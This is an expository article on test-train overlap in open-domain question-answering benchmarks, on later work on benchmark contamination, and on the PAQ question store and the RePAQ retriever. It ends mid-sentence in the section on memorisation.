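# PAQ and the critique of open-domain question answering tests at Meta FAIR London

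## How much of the open-domain QA tests was already in the training data?

Open-domain question answering (QA) is the task of answering short factual questions on any subject without being given a source passage. A typical question is "What does the zip in zip code stand for?", and the answer is Zone Improvement Plan. The task is useful for search engines and assistants, and by 2020 researchers were also using it to measure how much factual knowledge a language system can store or look up. Scores on the standard tests were rising fast.

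In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (2020), Patrick Lewis, Pontus Stenetorp and Sebastian Riedel found that about three in ten test questions across three widely used datasets also appeared, in slightly different words, in the training data. Lewis and Riedel listed affiliations with both Facebook AI Research (now Meta FAIR) and University College London, and Stenetorp with University College London alone. Members of the group later exploited the same weakness in PAQ, a store of 65 million machine-generated question-answer pairs.

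Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2021) published the final version under the same title at EACL, a European conference on computational linguistics, where it won the award for best short paper. The main overlap findings match those of the preprint, but Lewis and colleagues changed the average gap in system scores between repeated and new questions from 63 points to 61.

### The task and three ways of doing it

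*Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) defines the task purely by its input, a question string, and its output, an answer string. The system's designer decides where the evidence comes from. In reading comprehension, the older and easier task, the system receives the passage with the question.

The usual score is exact match. A scoring program takes the system's answer and the reference answers, puts them all in lower case, strips punctuation, removes articles and evens out the spaces. The system earns the point if its answer is then identical to any one of the references. Over $N$ questions, with $\hat{a}_i$ the system's answer to question $i$ and $s_{ij}$ the references for that question:

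$$\text{EM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \mathbf{1}\left[\text{norm}(\hat{a}_i) = \text{norm}(s_{ij})\right]$$

The rule is easy to apply and strict. In *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) checked 100 of a baseline reading system's answers that had been marked wrong. Twelve were partly right ("Napoleonic" instead of "Napoleonic Wars"), and three were correct but missing from the answer key.

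Open-domain QA systems differ in where they store knowledge. One question in the Natural Questions test set is "who plays max voice in a goofy movie", and the answer is Jason Marsden.

An open-book model would retrieve passages, usually from Wikipedia, and read them. It would look for text about the film and pull out, or write out, the name given for the voice of Max. Lee and colleagues built a system of this kind over English Wikipedia, which they cut into more than 13 million blocks of text with over 2,000 possible answer spans in each. Their system scores a span $s$ in block $b$ for question $q$ as

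$$S(b,s,q) = S_{\text{retr}}(b,q) + S_{\text{read}}(b,s,q)$$

The first term measures how well the block matches the question, using the inner product of their vectors. The second measures how well the span answers the question. The second term takes a lot of computation, so the system computes it only for the handful of blocks that score highest on the first. It then returns the span with the highest total score.

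A closed-book model answers from its trained parameters, without consulting any text. Its developers train it first on general text and then on question-answer pairs. A correct answer such as "Jason Marsden" doesn't show whether the model learned the film's cast from the general text or saw nearly the same question, with the same answer, among its training pairs.

A QA-pair retriever is the simplest of the three in principle. It stores a list of questions with their answers, finds the stored question most similar to the new one, and returns its answer. It can measure similarity by counting shared words, with more weight on rare ones (a method called TF-IDF), or by comparing vectors, as in open-book retrieval. The Natural Questions training set contains "who does max voice in a goofy movie". A retriever that stores only the training set could therefore get the matching test question right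 without any source of facts about cinema, and it would receive the same score as a system that had found and read the cast list.

### Where the questions came from

Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into Google Search. Crowdworkers marked the answer to each one as a span of text in a Wikipedia article. To make the open-domain version, Lee and colleagues removed the articles and kept only questions with answers of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words), because longer answers tend to be extracts from a page rather than names or dates. That left 79,168 questions for training, 8,757 for development (which researchers use for tuning) and 3,610 for testing.

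TriviaQA's questions come from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. Quiz writers know the answer before they write, and Lee and colleagues observe that they leave many hints that a person looking something up would not supply. Joshi and colleagues dropped questions of fewer than four tokens as too simple or too vague, and released an unfiltered set of 110,495 pairs, split at random into 80% training, 10% development and 10% test. The open-domain version has 78,785 training, 8,837 development and 11,313 test questions. Its test set is TriviaQA's original development set, and its development set comes from the original training data.

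WebQuestions, from 2013, is much smaller, with 3,778 training and 2,032 test questions. Its makers built it by crawling Google Suggest, the service that completes half-typed queries, starting from "Where was Barack Obama born?". They removed the entity, or the words before or after it, from each question and ran what was left as a query. *Enhanced vectors for top-k document retrieval in Question Answering* (2022) reports that each query yielded five candidate questions, which were added to the queue, until the crawl had visited a million questions. The makers sent a random 100,000 to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who answered from Freebase, a large database of facts, or marked the question as unanswerable. At least two workers gave identical annotations for 6,642 of them. The answers were Freebase entries, and in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017) the team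 behind DrQA, an early open-book system, replaced each entry with its name.

The question-answer pairs in all three datasets were split at random into training and test sets. No question appears word for word in both sets, so a search for exact duplicates would have found nothing wrong. But popular facts attract many questions, so some test questions are paraphrases of training questions. For example, "In British legend, what is the name of King Arthurs sword?" is a TriviaQA test question, and "what was the name of king arthur's sword?" is in the training set.

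If a pool of questions contains paraphrases, splitting it at random is likely to put paraphrases of test questions in the training set. The open-domain training set contains about 71% of the full TriviaQA pool, so if a test question has one paraphrase elsewhere in the pool, the chance that the paraphrase is in the training set is about 71%. With two paraphrases, the chance that at least one is in the training set is about 92%.

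### Two kinds of overlap

Lewis and colleagues distinguished two ways a test item can repeat the training data. A test item is a pair $(q, a)$, where $q$ is the question and $a = \{s_1, \dots, s_n\}$ is the set of acceptable reference answers.

- The item has answer overlap if some training pair $(q', a')$ shares at least one reference answer with it, that is, if $a \cap a' \neq \emptyset$ after the same normalisation that exact match uses.
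- The item has question overlap if some training pair $(q'', a'')$ exists in which $q''$ is a paraphrase of $q$ and the answer is the same.

A computer can find repeated answers by comparing strings, and the authors ran that comparison over every question in the three test sets. Deciding whether two questions ask the same thing requires a judgement about meaning. The authors expected rules or automatic paraphrase detectors to make mistakes in both directions. For example, "Whens the last time the patriots played the eagles" and "when did the philadelphia eagles last win the super bowl" share many words but ask different things, while two questions about the same fact may share hardly any.

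Three expert annotators checked a random sample of 1,000 test questions from each dataset. Nobody can compare a question with 79,000 others by eye, so a search through the answers first selected candidates. A training question became a candidate if one of its reference answers matched, contained or was contained in one of the test question's reference answers. If more than 50 training questions qualified, the annotators saw the 50 with the most words in common with the test question. If none qualified, the test question was automatically counted as having no question overlap. The annotators marked any candidates that paraphrased the test question and had the same answer.

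To check consistency, two annotators labelled the same 100 examples and agreed on 93%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.85. This implies that two people labelling at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about 53%. The agreement is good for a judgement as loose as whether two questions ask the same thing.

### The results

| Dataset | Answer overlap | Question overlap | Answer overlap only (by subtraction) | No overlap |
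|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 63.6% | 32.5% | about 31% | 36.4% |
| TriviaQA | 71.7% | 33.6% | about 38% | 28.3% |
| WebQuestions | 57.9% | 27.5% | about 30% | 42.1% |

Question overlap is the more damaging figure. The margin of error for a sample of 1,000 is roughly three percentage points either way, so the difference between Natural Questions and TriviaQA is not meaningful. The WebQuestions figure does look lower, but it is still striking because the WebQuestions training set is about a twentieth the size of the other two and so has far fewer questions that could match a test question. In Natural Questions, test questions with at least one duplicate in the training set had 2.8 on average.

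Lewis and colleagues sorted 100 pairs of overlapping test and training questions by difficulty, and 81 differed by only a word or two. For example, the Natural Questions test set contains "Who played pink in pink floyd the wall", and its training set contains "who played pink in the movie the wall" (the answer is Bob Geldof). Another 14 pairs required some ability to recognise a paraphrase. The questions "who led the conquest of the incas in south america" and "conquistador who defeated the incan empire in peru", both answered by Francisco Pizarro, share little wording besides the reference to the Incas.

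The remaining five required real understanding of language. In the paper's example, one question asks for the North Sea island where both St Aidan and St Cuthbert lived. The other asks for the English island where the Irish-born Aidan founded a monastery in 653, and adds that a 1970s folk-rock band had the same name. A system has to know or work out a fair amount to see that the answer to both is Lindisfarne. But such pairs are rare, and for most of the overlapping questions a system only needs to spot a near-identical sentence.

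Answer overlap is a weaker sort of leak. A random sample of the overlapping answers includes "India", "2011", "Zeus" and "8", while the answers without overlap are more specific, such as "Death in the afternoon", "ice-cream sundae" and "1,020 – 1,080 kg". Knowing that "India" was once the answer to something gives little help with a new question. But if every answer to a test question also occurs in training, a system can choose from a fixed list of training answers. A system limited to that list could in principle score 63.6% on Natural Questions, well above what the open-book models of 2020 achieved.

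TriviaQA's high answer overlap of 71.7% partly reflects how it stores answers. It accepts any Wikipedia alias of the correct entity, and its questions have 13.7 reference answers on average, against 2.4 for WebQuestions and 1.2 for Natural Questions. Two items count as overlapping if they share any answer string, so longer lists give more chances of a match. Some of these matches could be accidental, where Wikipedia lists the same surname as an alias for two different people. The 14-point lead over WebQuestions is therefore weaker evidence of repeated content than it seems, and the question overlap figures, which depend on human judgement, are much closer together.

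### Why the true figure is probably higher

Lewis and colleagues describe their question overlap figures as a lower bound because annotators saw only the candidate duplicates that a search found by matching answers. If one copy of a question has the answer "UK" and the other "Great Britain", neither string contains the other, so the pair never reaches an annotator unless an alias connects them. The limit of 50 candidates can also exclude duplicates. For a very common answer, such as a large country, it discards the candidates that share the fewest words with the test question, and heavily reworded duplicates would be among these.

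There is also some error in the other direction, because the annotators sometimes accepted questions that don't quite match. One WebQuestions pair they accepted matches "where was bin laden found and killed?" with "what country was osama bin laden killed in?", and the answer to both is given as Abbottabad, a city. Another matches a question about when the Mets last won the World Series with one about when they won the pennant, which is a different title. A strict reader would reject these pairs, but they still matter for the test because a system that returned the stored answer would have been marked correct.

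A second count, by an overlapping team, started from the questions. In *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021) used software to split each question into its question word, verb, named entities and remaining phrases. A test question became a candidate for overlap if all of its parts occurred together in one training question. Four annotators then compared the candidates with the training questions closest to them in spelling. They confirmed overlap for 837 of the 3,610 Natural Questions test items (23%), 458 of 2,000 sampled from TriviaQA (23%) and 501 of the 2,032 in WebQuestions (25%). These figures are lower than the first set, and they too are minimums, because 1,071 of the Natural Questions items fell into none of the study's categories and the annotators could not count duplicates that the software had failed to propose.

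## How well did systems answer questions they had not seen?

To score repeated and new questions separately, Lewis and colleagues divided each test set into groups by overlap and evaluated seven systems on each group. They obtained the test answers of four published systems from the developers and built the other three systems themselves.

### Scores on repeated and new questions

Three of the systems are open-book models. Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR) finds Wikipedia passages by comparing vectors and extracts its answer from them. Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) retrieves passages in the same way but writes its answer with a language model called BART. Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), the strongest of the three, retrieves 100 passages and uses them all together to write its answer.

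Two more, a large version of BART and T5-11B, are closed-book models. T5-11B is much bigger, with 11 billion parameters, and had extra training in filling in missing names and dates. The last two systems are QA-pair retrievers that store only the training set. The "dense" one compares questions using vectors from DPR's retriever, and the other uses TF-IDF.

Their exact match scores on Natural Questions, in percent, were:

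| System | Type | Total | Question overlap | Answer overlap only | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | Open-book | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG | Open-book | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR | Open-book | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5-11B | Closed-book | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | Closed-book | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Dense nearest neighbour | QA-pair retriever | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
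| TF-IDF nearest neighbour | QA-pair retriever | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

The question overlap column measures how well a system remembers the training pairs, and the "answer overlap only" column measures whether it can pick the right training answer for a new question. Neither method works in the no-overlap column, where the system has to produce an answer that was not in the training set.

The dense nearest-neighbour model can only return answers from the training pairs. It gets 7% of the "answer overlap only" group right because the most similar stored question sometimes has the same answer despite asking something else, and it can't get anything right in the no-overlap group. BART was trained on a large amount of general text and could generate any answer. Yet the two models have almost the same total, and their scores are close in every column. The nearest-neighbour model is slightly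 ahead on TriviaQA (28.9% against 26.7%) and slightly behind on WebQuestions (26.4% against 27.4%).

BART answered only 0.8% of the questions with new answers correctly, which suggests that it got very little from its general pretraining. These results don't prove that it answers by looking up a similar question, but someone who saw only the total scores could not tell a language model from a list of old questions. T5-11B scored 9.4% on questions with new answers, but it did best on repeated questions, where it beat every other system. Its developers had also trained it on the development set, which added about 10% more data. Lewis and colleagues did not check that set for duplicates, so a few of its "new" questions may have been repeats.

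The overlap rates make it possible to estimate how much of each total came from repeated questions. On Natural Questions the three groups make up about 32.5%, 31.1% and 36.4% of the test. Multiplying each group's score by its share gives:

$$\text{BART: } 0.325 \times 67.6 + 0.311 \times 10.2 + 0.364 \times 0.8 = 21.97 + 3.17 + 0.29 = 25.43$$

$$\text{FiD: } 0.325 \times 71.3 + 0.311 \times 48.3 + 0.364 \times 34.5 = 23.17 + 15.02 + 12.56 = 50.75$$

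Both sums fall about a point short of the reported totals, which is reasonable given that the question overlap rate comes from a sample of 1,000. About 86% of BART's correct answers and 46% of FiD's were to repeated questions, but these questions account for only about one point of FiD's 25-point lead. On the other two groups combined, FiD would score about 41% and BART about 5%, so the gap between them is much wider on new questions than on the full test.

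Across the 19 pairs of scores in the preprint's table, which covers three datasets, the average difference between the question-overlap and no-overlap groups is 60 points. This is closer to the 61 that Lewis and colleagues published than to the preprint's 63. The average depends heavily on the mix of systems. It is 49 points for the open-book models, 66 for the closed-book models and 70 for the nearest-neighbour models, which score zero on the no-overlap group by design.

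### How much of the gap is memorisation?

The groups differ in more than whether the training set contained the question, so the gap does not measure memorisation alone. As Lewis and colleagues concede, common answers such as countries, whole numbers and public figures should be scarcer in the no-overlap group. A system that answers new questions about common subjects well could still do badly on obscure ones. Repeated questions also tend to be about popular facts, which Wikipedia probably states more often and more plainly.

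Comparing systems on the same group of questions avoids some of this difficulty. FiD answered 34.5% of the no-overlap questions, so a system that can consult Wikipedia can answer at least a third of them. Obscurity alone therefore can't explain why BART answered fewer than 1%. The comparison is less informative about FiD itself, because it doesn't show how many of the repeated questions FiD would have answered without seeing them in training.

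When Liu and colleagues replaced FiD's retrieved passages with random ones, it got almost nothing right, which suggests that it did not simply recall its answers. If FiD had stored the answers to repeated questions and used them regardless of the passages, it should still have answered many of those questions correctly. Training on a duplicate question may still have helped it find or recognise the right passage. So although 46% of FiD's score came from repeated questions, the share that came from memorising their answers could be much smaller.

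Lewis and colleagues compared each trained system's scores on different questions. They did not run the direct test, which would be to delete the duplicates from the training set, retrain each system and score it on the same questions again. Their results are strong evidence that the benchmark rewards memorisation, but they don't measure precisely how much each system relied on it.

### New combinations and new entities

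A question can be new because it mentions something that never came up in training, or because it combines familiar things in a new way. Liu and colleagues split each question into parts with software and used the parts to separate these cases. Let $S_q$ be the set of parts in test question $q$.

- It is an overlap question, as before, if $S_q \subseteq S_{q'}$ for some training question $q'$.
- It tests compositional generalisation if several training questions together contain all of its parts, but no single one does: $S_q \subseteq \bigcup_i S_{q'_i}$ and $S_q \not\subseteq S_{q'_i}$ for each $i$.
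- It is a novel-entity question if it names at least one entity, such as a person, place or song, that no training question mentions.

For example, "when is the next scandal episode coming out" counts as a new combination because the training set has a question with the same form about the series *Fairy Tail* and mentions *Scandal* elsewhere. Annotators rejected "what is the corporate tax rate in great britain" because the training set already has a question about the rate of corporation tax in the UK. After these checks, Natural Questions had 1,105 questions with new combinations and 597 with new entities.

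| System | Overlap | New combination | New entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 78.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |
| RAG | 75.8 | 30.4 | 37.7 |
| DPR | 71.3 | 25.9 | 33.8 |
| T5-11B | 81.5 | 17.5 | 12.6 |
| BART | 76.3 | 5.9 | 3.4 |

The open-book models did better on unfamiliar entities than on new combinations of familiar ones. This makes some sense, because a passage can supply facts about a name that is new to the system. The closed-book models showed the opposite pattern. They rely on what they learned about an entity during training, and they may have learned nothing about an obscure one.

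Liu and colleagues suggest that closed-book models often reuse answers from superficially similar training questions. They note that 63% of T5-11B's answers to new-combination questions, and 53% of its answers to new-entity questions, also occur in the training data. This is weak evidence, since about 64% of the correct answers in the whole test set occur there too.

To test whether unfamiliar names were causing FiD's errors, the researchers took 100 questions that each named a single entity absent from the training set. They replaced the name, in both the question and the retrieved passages, with one from the training set. FiD gave the same answer in 73% of cases. Some of the changed answers came from faults in the swapping, and three changed from wrong to right. FiD could evidently use the surrounding text without knowing the name. But the researchers retrieved the passages before swapping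 the names, so the experiment didn't test whether an unfamiliar name makes retrieval harder.

Some of the apparent failure to generalise certainly came from search, because a system can hardly extract an answer from passages that don't contain it. DPR's retriever put a passage containing the answer among its top 20 for 89.5% of overlap questions, compared with 74.7% for new combinations and 75.4% for new entities.

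FiD reads 100 passages, which raises the retrieval rates to 92.0% for overlap, 82.4% for new combinations and 83.1% for new entities. If FiD succeeded only when one of the passages contained the answer, it was right on about 86%, 49% and 57% of the questions whose answers were retrieved. Most of the gap between overlap and the other two categories therefore remains even when the retriever finds the answer. This calculation probably overstates how well the retriever did, because a passage can contain the answer without enough context to connect it to the question.

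On new combinations of familiar entities, FiD's accuracy fell as the entities became more common in the training set. Many of the most common entities were countries, for which a search returns many relevant pages with plausible wrong answers. When asked how many farmers there are in the USA, FiD gave the number of farms, 2.2 million, instead of the correct answer, 3.2 million. Other questions were ambiguous. For example, FiD gave a US congressman's salary for 2008 and was marked wrong because the answer key had the figure for 2012. Errors like these lower the score on new questions but have little to do with what a system memorised.

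### Duplicates in the training data of current models

The systems of 2020 learned the task from at most about 90,000 question-answer pairs, which a few annotators could sample and check. Current language models train on trillions of words, and most developers don't release their data. The Allen Institute for AI did release the data for its Olmo 3 models. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched that data for semantic duplicates, which are training items that match a test item in content but not in wording. They studied programming and reasoning benchmarks, so they didn't measure how many trivia questions have duplicates.

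They converted about 260 gigabytes of text into vectors, made up of a 1% sample of the data from the first stage of training and all of the data from later stages. For each test item, they found the closest training items and used language models to judge whether these were duplicates. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems in a set from the programming contest site CodeForces.

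These rates are not directly comparable with the 33% question overlap in Natural Questions, because Spiesberger and colleagues also counted a training item if it posed a more general problem or supplied the key idea for solving the test item. They treated a test item as affected if any of its 100 closest matches in a training dataset qualified, so a small rate of false alarms could raise the total considerably. To limit this, they had a stronger model recheck the flagged pairs. The totals could also be too low, because the search left out 99% of the first-stage data and the first judge missed some duplicates. On a hand-labelled sample, it missed 30% of the CodeForces duplicates in which one problem covered only part of the other.

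Developers try to remove test items from training data, mostly by looking for shared strings of text. Spiesberger and colleagues ran the filters described in several model releases on the duplicates they had found. No single filter removed more than 6.5%, and all the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

The practice continues in recent models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open-source language models, describes a search for runs of eight matching units of text and acknowledges that the search will not find paraphrased or translated items. A search for eight matching words in a row would miss the pair of questions about Max's voice in *A Goofy Movie*, because they share at most six words in a row.

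Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether duplicates change scores on MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in short stories. They had found no duplicates of MuSR items in Olmo's later-stage data, so they could control the number of duplicates themselves. They split the benchmark's 250 items in half and wrote four semantic duplicates of each item in one half. They trained three models on 10,000 examples that included these 500 duplicates, and trained a second copy of each model on 10,000 clean examples. They estimated that an MBPP item naturally has four duplicates per 10,000 examples.

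After ten passes through the data, the models trained on duplicates scored 13 to 17 points higher than the clean ones on the duplicated half, and 10 to 11 points higher on the other half, whose items had no duplicates in the training examples. The result for Olmo is the least secure. Its two versions did equally well on the other half after five passes, and part of the later difference arose because the clean version fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

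The gain on the other half is a problem for Lewis and colleagues' method. They treated the no-overlap group as a test of generalisation, unaffected by repeated questions. If duplicates of some items also raise scores on the rest of the benchmark, a no-overlap score can be inflated too.

Whether this counts as cheating depends on how much the learning carries over to other tests. In separate experiments, training on MuSR duplicates did not improve Olmo's score on a different set of detective puzzles, but Olmo scored close to chance on those puzzles, so they may have been too hard to show an improvement. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised its score on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks like useful learning. On a set of logic puzzles, semantic duplicates barely helped, and one kind lowered the score.

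### Rewording as a test for contamination

When the training data is secret, researchers can reword a benchmark and see whether a model's score drops. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) uses this approach. The assumption is that a model with the required skill will do equally well on both versions, while one that memorised the published items will do better on the original.

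*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt the first half of that assumption. The researchers tested 13 models on reworded questions from four benchmarks, including SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Automatic checks removed rewordings that changed the meaning, and human annotators agreed with those checks on 97% of the SimpleQA pairs they examined. The researchers also turned off randomness in the models' answers, so any change came from the wording.

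OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the SimpleQA questions correctly in their original wording. Scoring each question by the model's most common result across all its versions gave 38.4%. Yet for 14% of the questions, the result for the original wording (right, wrong or declined to answer) differed from the most common result. Memorising the test could explain why some correct answers became wrong after rewording, but not why some wrong answers became correct.

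A model that answers only the original version of a question has not necessarily seen it before, because the rewording may be harder. This is less of a problem for averages over many questions, since changes in difficulty tend to cancel out, while memorised wording should consistently favour the original. But a single question will still look contaminated if its rewording happens to be harder for every model.

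Comparing a model's scores on original and reworded test questions can also fail to reveal that its training data contained the originals. BART scored 67.6% on test questions it had seen only in different words, so it was already recognising paraphrases. A model like that could do just as well on the reworded test as on the original.

### Finding the answers during the test

Unlike the open-book models of 2020, which searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia, current research agents search the live web, where they can find the test itself. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this on six medical and scientific benchmarks, mainly with Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose searches they could inspect. The agent retrieved a page with both the question and its answer for about a quarter of the 2,089 questions from MedMCQA, a benchmark whose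 questions come from Indian medical entrance exams and have been copied by many websites.

The effect on scores is harder to establish. Wang and colleagues report that scores were inflated by up to 4 points, with the largest effect on 149 biology and chemistry questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. The agent answered 24.8% of those questions correctly, compared with 20.8% of the 77 for which its searches returned no web addresses linked to benchmarks or exam sites, a difference that matches the reported inflation. But the two sets may differ in difficulty, and the agent retrieved an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions.

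Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages that contained both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. It scored 97% without web search and 99% with it, so the leaked answers could have added very little to its score.

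## How do PAQ and RePAQ answer questions by preparing them in advance?

The nearest-neighbour systems scored zero on questions with new answers because they stored only the training set. In *PAQ*, Lewis, Wu and colleagues (2021) kept the look-up method but built a much larger store. They generated 65 million question-answer pairs from Wikipedia, named the collection Probably Asked Questions (PAQ), and built a retriever, RePAQ, to search it.

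Their starting point was that the questions people ask, together with the answers, follow a probability distribution $P(q,a)$. Some questions are much more common than others, so a large enough sample of generated questions should include many that people later ask. If a generator has probability $p$ of producing a particular question each time it runs, the chance that the question turns up at least once in $N$ independent runs is

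$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-Np}$$

Over 65 million runs, a question with a one-in-10-million chance of appearing in each run is almost certain to appear at least once. At one in a billion per run, the probability falls to about 6%. The real pipeline goes through Wikipedia passage by passage instead of drawing questions independently, but it should still cover popular questions better than obscure ones.

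### From a Wikipedia passage to a stored question

PAQ contains the question "who created the dutch comic strip panda", with the answer Martin Toonder. The pipeline made this pair from a roughly 100-word Wikipedia passage that mentions Toonder.

Wikipedia yields 21 million passages of this length, and many contain nothing that people are likely to ask about. A passage selection model, trained on passages that answer Natural Questions queries, scored all 21 million, and the researchers used the top 10 million. The model was tuned to miss as few useful passages as possible, and it found 84.7% of the useful passages for the Natural Questions development set.

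The pipeline then picked out phrases in the passage that could be answers, such as Toonder's name. The researchers used two extractors: a standard tool that finds names and dates, and a model trained on Natural Questions to recognize phrases that are likely to be answers. The trained model covered more of the benchmark answers than the standard tool, and the two together covered the most. More than 90% of the answers in the Natural Questions and TriviaQA development sets also occur in PAQ.

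Next, a language model took the passage with one answer marked and wrote a question with that answer. It had learned from the benchmarks' training questions, so it tended to write in their style. For answers from the learned extractor, the pipeline kept up to four versions of the question. The pipeline produced 279 million different questions.

The last step was filtering, which kept about 23% of the generated questions. Earlier projects had used local filtering, which gives a reading system the question and its source passage and keeps the question if the system finds the intended answer. This could let through a question like "who created the comic strip", which makes no sense on its own, because a system with the passage in front of it could still answer "Martin Toonder". PAQ used global filtering, in which a version of FiD receives the question without the passage and has to search all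 of Wikipedia. If FiD doesn't return the intended answer, the pipeline drops the question.

The researchers inspected 50 questions and judged that 82% accurately reflected the passage and gave enough detail to locate the answer. With such a small sample, the true figure could easily be 10 points higher or lower. Another 16% got the meaning of the answer wrong. For example, one passage places the Kerch Peninsula at the eastern end of the Crimean Peninsula, but the generator produced "what is the eastern end of the kerch peninsula". Some ambiguous questions also remained after filtering. PAQ gives England as the answer to "pinewood is a village in which country", but there is also a Pinewood in the United States.

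### How RePAQ finds the right question

RePAQ turns the new question $q$ and every stored question $q_i$ into vectors with the same embedding function $h$. It can use one function for both because it compares questions with questions, whereas DPR has separate functions for questions and passages. The system computes the stored vectors in advance, finds the one with the largest inner product with the new vector, and returns that question's answer:

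$$\hat{a} = a_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i \; h(q)^\top h(q_i)$$

Ideally, the researchers would have trained $h$ on pairs of questions that people had labelled as paraphrases, but they had no such collection on the scale they needed. They trained it indirectly, with the help of a generator that writes answers. For each training question, the retriever selects $k$ stored pairs and the generator reads the question alongside each of them. If $s_i = h(q)^\top h(q_i)$ is the retriever's score for pair $i$, and $g_i$ is the probability that the generator gives the correct answer $a$ after reading that pair, the combined probability is

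$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \pi_i\, g_i, \qquad \pi_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{s_j}}$$

Training increases $\log P(a \mid q)$, and its derivative shows what happens to each score:

$$\frac{\partial \log P(a \mid q)}{\partial s_i} = \pi_i \left( \frac{g_i}{P(a \mid q)} - 1 \right)$$

Training raises a pair's score if the pair helps the generator more than the average retrieved pair does, and lowers it if the pair helps less. The retriever therefore learns to favour useful questions without labelled paraphrases. After training, RePAQ no longer needs the generator.

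Chen, Verga and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Pre-trained Language Models with QA-Memory for Open-Domain Question Answering*, point out that this method requires many training examples and repeated recomputing of the stored vectors as $h$ changes. When they reproduced RePAQ on the small WebQuestions dataset, it scored only 37.6%, compared with 45.2% for RAG.

An optional reranker can improve on the retriever's choice. It reads the new question with each of the 50 best matches and their answers, then picks one. For "what is the meaning of the name didymus", the retriever's top match was "what language does the name didymus come from", with the answer Greek. The correct answer, twin, was in fifth place, attached to a question about the Greek word "didyma". The retriever compares only the questions, but the reranker can also check whether the answer is the right type.

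### Accuracy and speed

These are the exact match scores on the two larger benchmarks, in percent:

| System | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| RePAQ, retriever only | 41.2 | 38.8 |
| RePAQ with reranker | 47.7 | 50.7 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 56.8 |
| FiD-large | 51.4 | 67.6 |

On Natural Questions, RePAQ beat RAG without reading any text at test time beyond the stored pairs. It did worse than RAG on TriviaQA, even after its score rose to 52.1% with training on both datasets. TriviaQA's questions are very specific, and the closest questions in PAQ usually contain less detail.

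The filter may also be a cause. It was trained on Natural Questions and answered only 53.1% of TriviaQA's questions correctly, so it probably discarded many good trivia questions that it could not answer. Lewis and colleagues expected a stronger filter to help but did not test one. The filter's accuracy doesn't strictly limit RePAQ's, however. On Natural Questions, the filter scored 46.1%, slightly below RePAQ, because a generated question can be easier to answer than the test question it paraphrases.

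To measure the effect of filtering, the researchers gave RePAQ different stores and scored it on the Natural Questions development set:

| Stored pairs | Number | Retriever only | With reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, no filter | 58.0 million | 21.6 | 30.6 |
| Generated, local filter | 31.7 million | 28.3 | 34.9 |
| Generated, global filter | 14.1 million | 38.6 | 44.3 |
| All of PAQ | 64.9 million | 41.6 | 46.4 |

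A store with only the Natural Questions training pairs scored 27.9% without the reranker. The 58 million unfiltered questions scored lower than that, and local filtering barely closed the gap. Global filtering kept fewer than half as many questions as local filtering but scored 10 points higher. After that, more than quadrupling the store added only 3 points.

RePAQ's main advantage is speed, because it looks up answers prepared in advance. On a machine with one graphics processor, FiD-large answered one question every two seconds. The smallest RePAQ retriever answered 1,400 per second and scored 40.9%. Adding a small reranker raised the score to 45.7% but reduced the speed to 55 questions per second. The most accurate version answered six per second, still 12 times as fast as FiD-large. The fast search index for all of PAQ was 220 gigabytes, although the researchers expected that it could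 be compressed considerably. They entered much smaller versions in the EfficientQA competition.

### Knowing when not to answer

RePAQ's scores are also a useful measure of confidence. A new question that closely matches a stored one gets a high score, while a low score means PAQ probably has no suitable question. RePAQ can therefore do selective question answering, which means declining to answer when confidence is below a threshold.

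When each system answered only the 75% of Natural Questions test questions it was most confident about, RePAQ got 59% of them right and FiD got 55%. When each answered only 50%, RePAQ led by more than 10 percentage points. FiD was more accurate only when the systems had to answer more than 85% of the questions. On TriviaQA, where FiD is much stronger overall, RePAQ was more accurate only when the systems answered less than 50% of the questions.

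The probability FiD gave its own answer was a poor guide to whether that answer was right. Training a separate model to predict FiD's mistakes helped, but using RePAQ's score to choose which questions FiD should answer helped more.

RePAQ can also be combined with FiD, answering the questions it is confident about and passing the rest to FiD. On Natural Questions, RePAQ handled 57% of the questions and the combination scored 52.3%, about a point more than FiD-large alone, at 2.1 times the speed. Most of the speed-up comes from sending FiD only 43% of the questions, which on its own would make the system about 2.3 times as fast. With a lower confidence threshold, RePAQ handled 80% of the questions, and the combination matched FiD's accuracy at 4.6 times the speed. On TriviaQA, the combination scored 67.3%, slightly less than FiD's 67.6%.

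### Is this memorisation?

RePAQ certainly works by looking things up. When it answered correctly, the question it had retrieved was a paraphrase of the test question in 89% of cases, and 9% of the test questions are in PAQ word for word. But its scores on the overlap groups of Natural Questions are very different from BART's:

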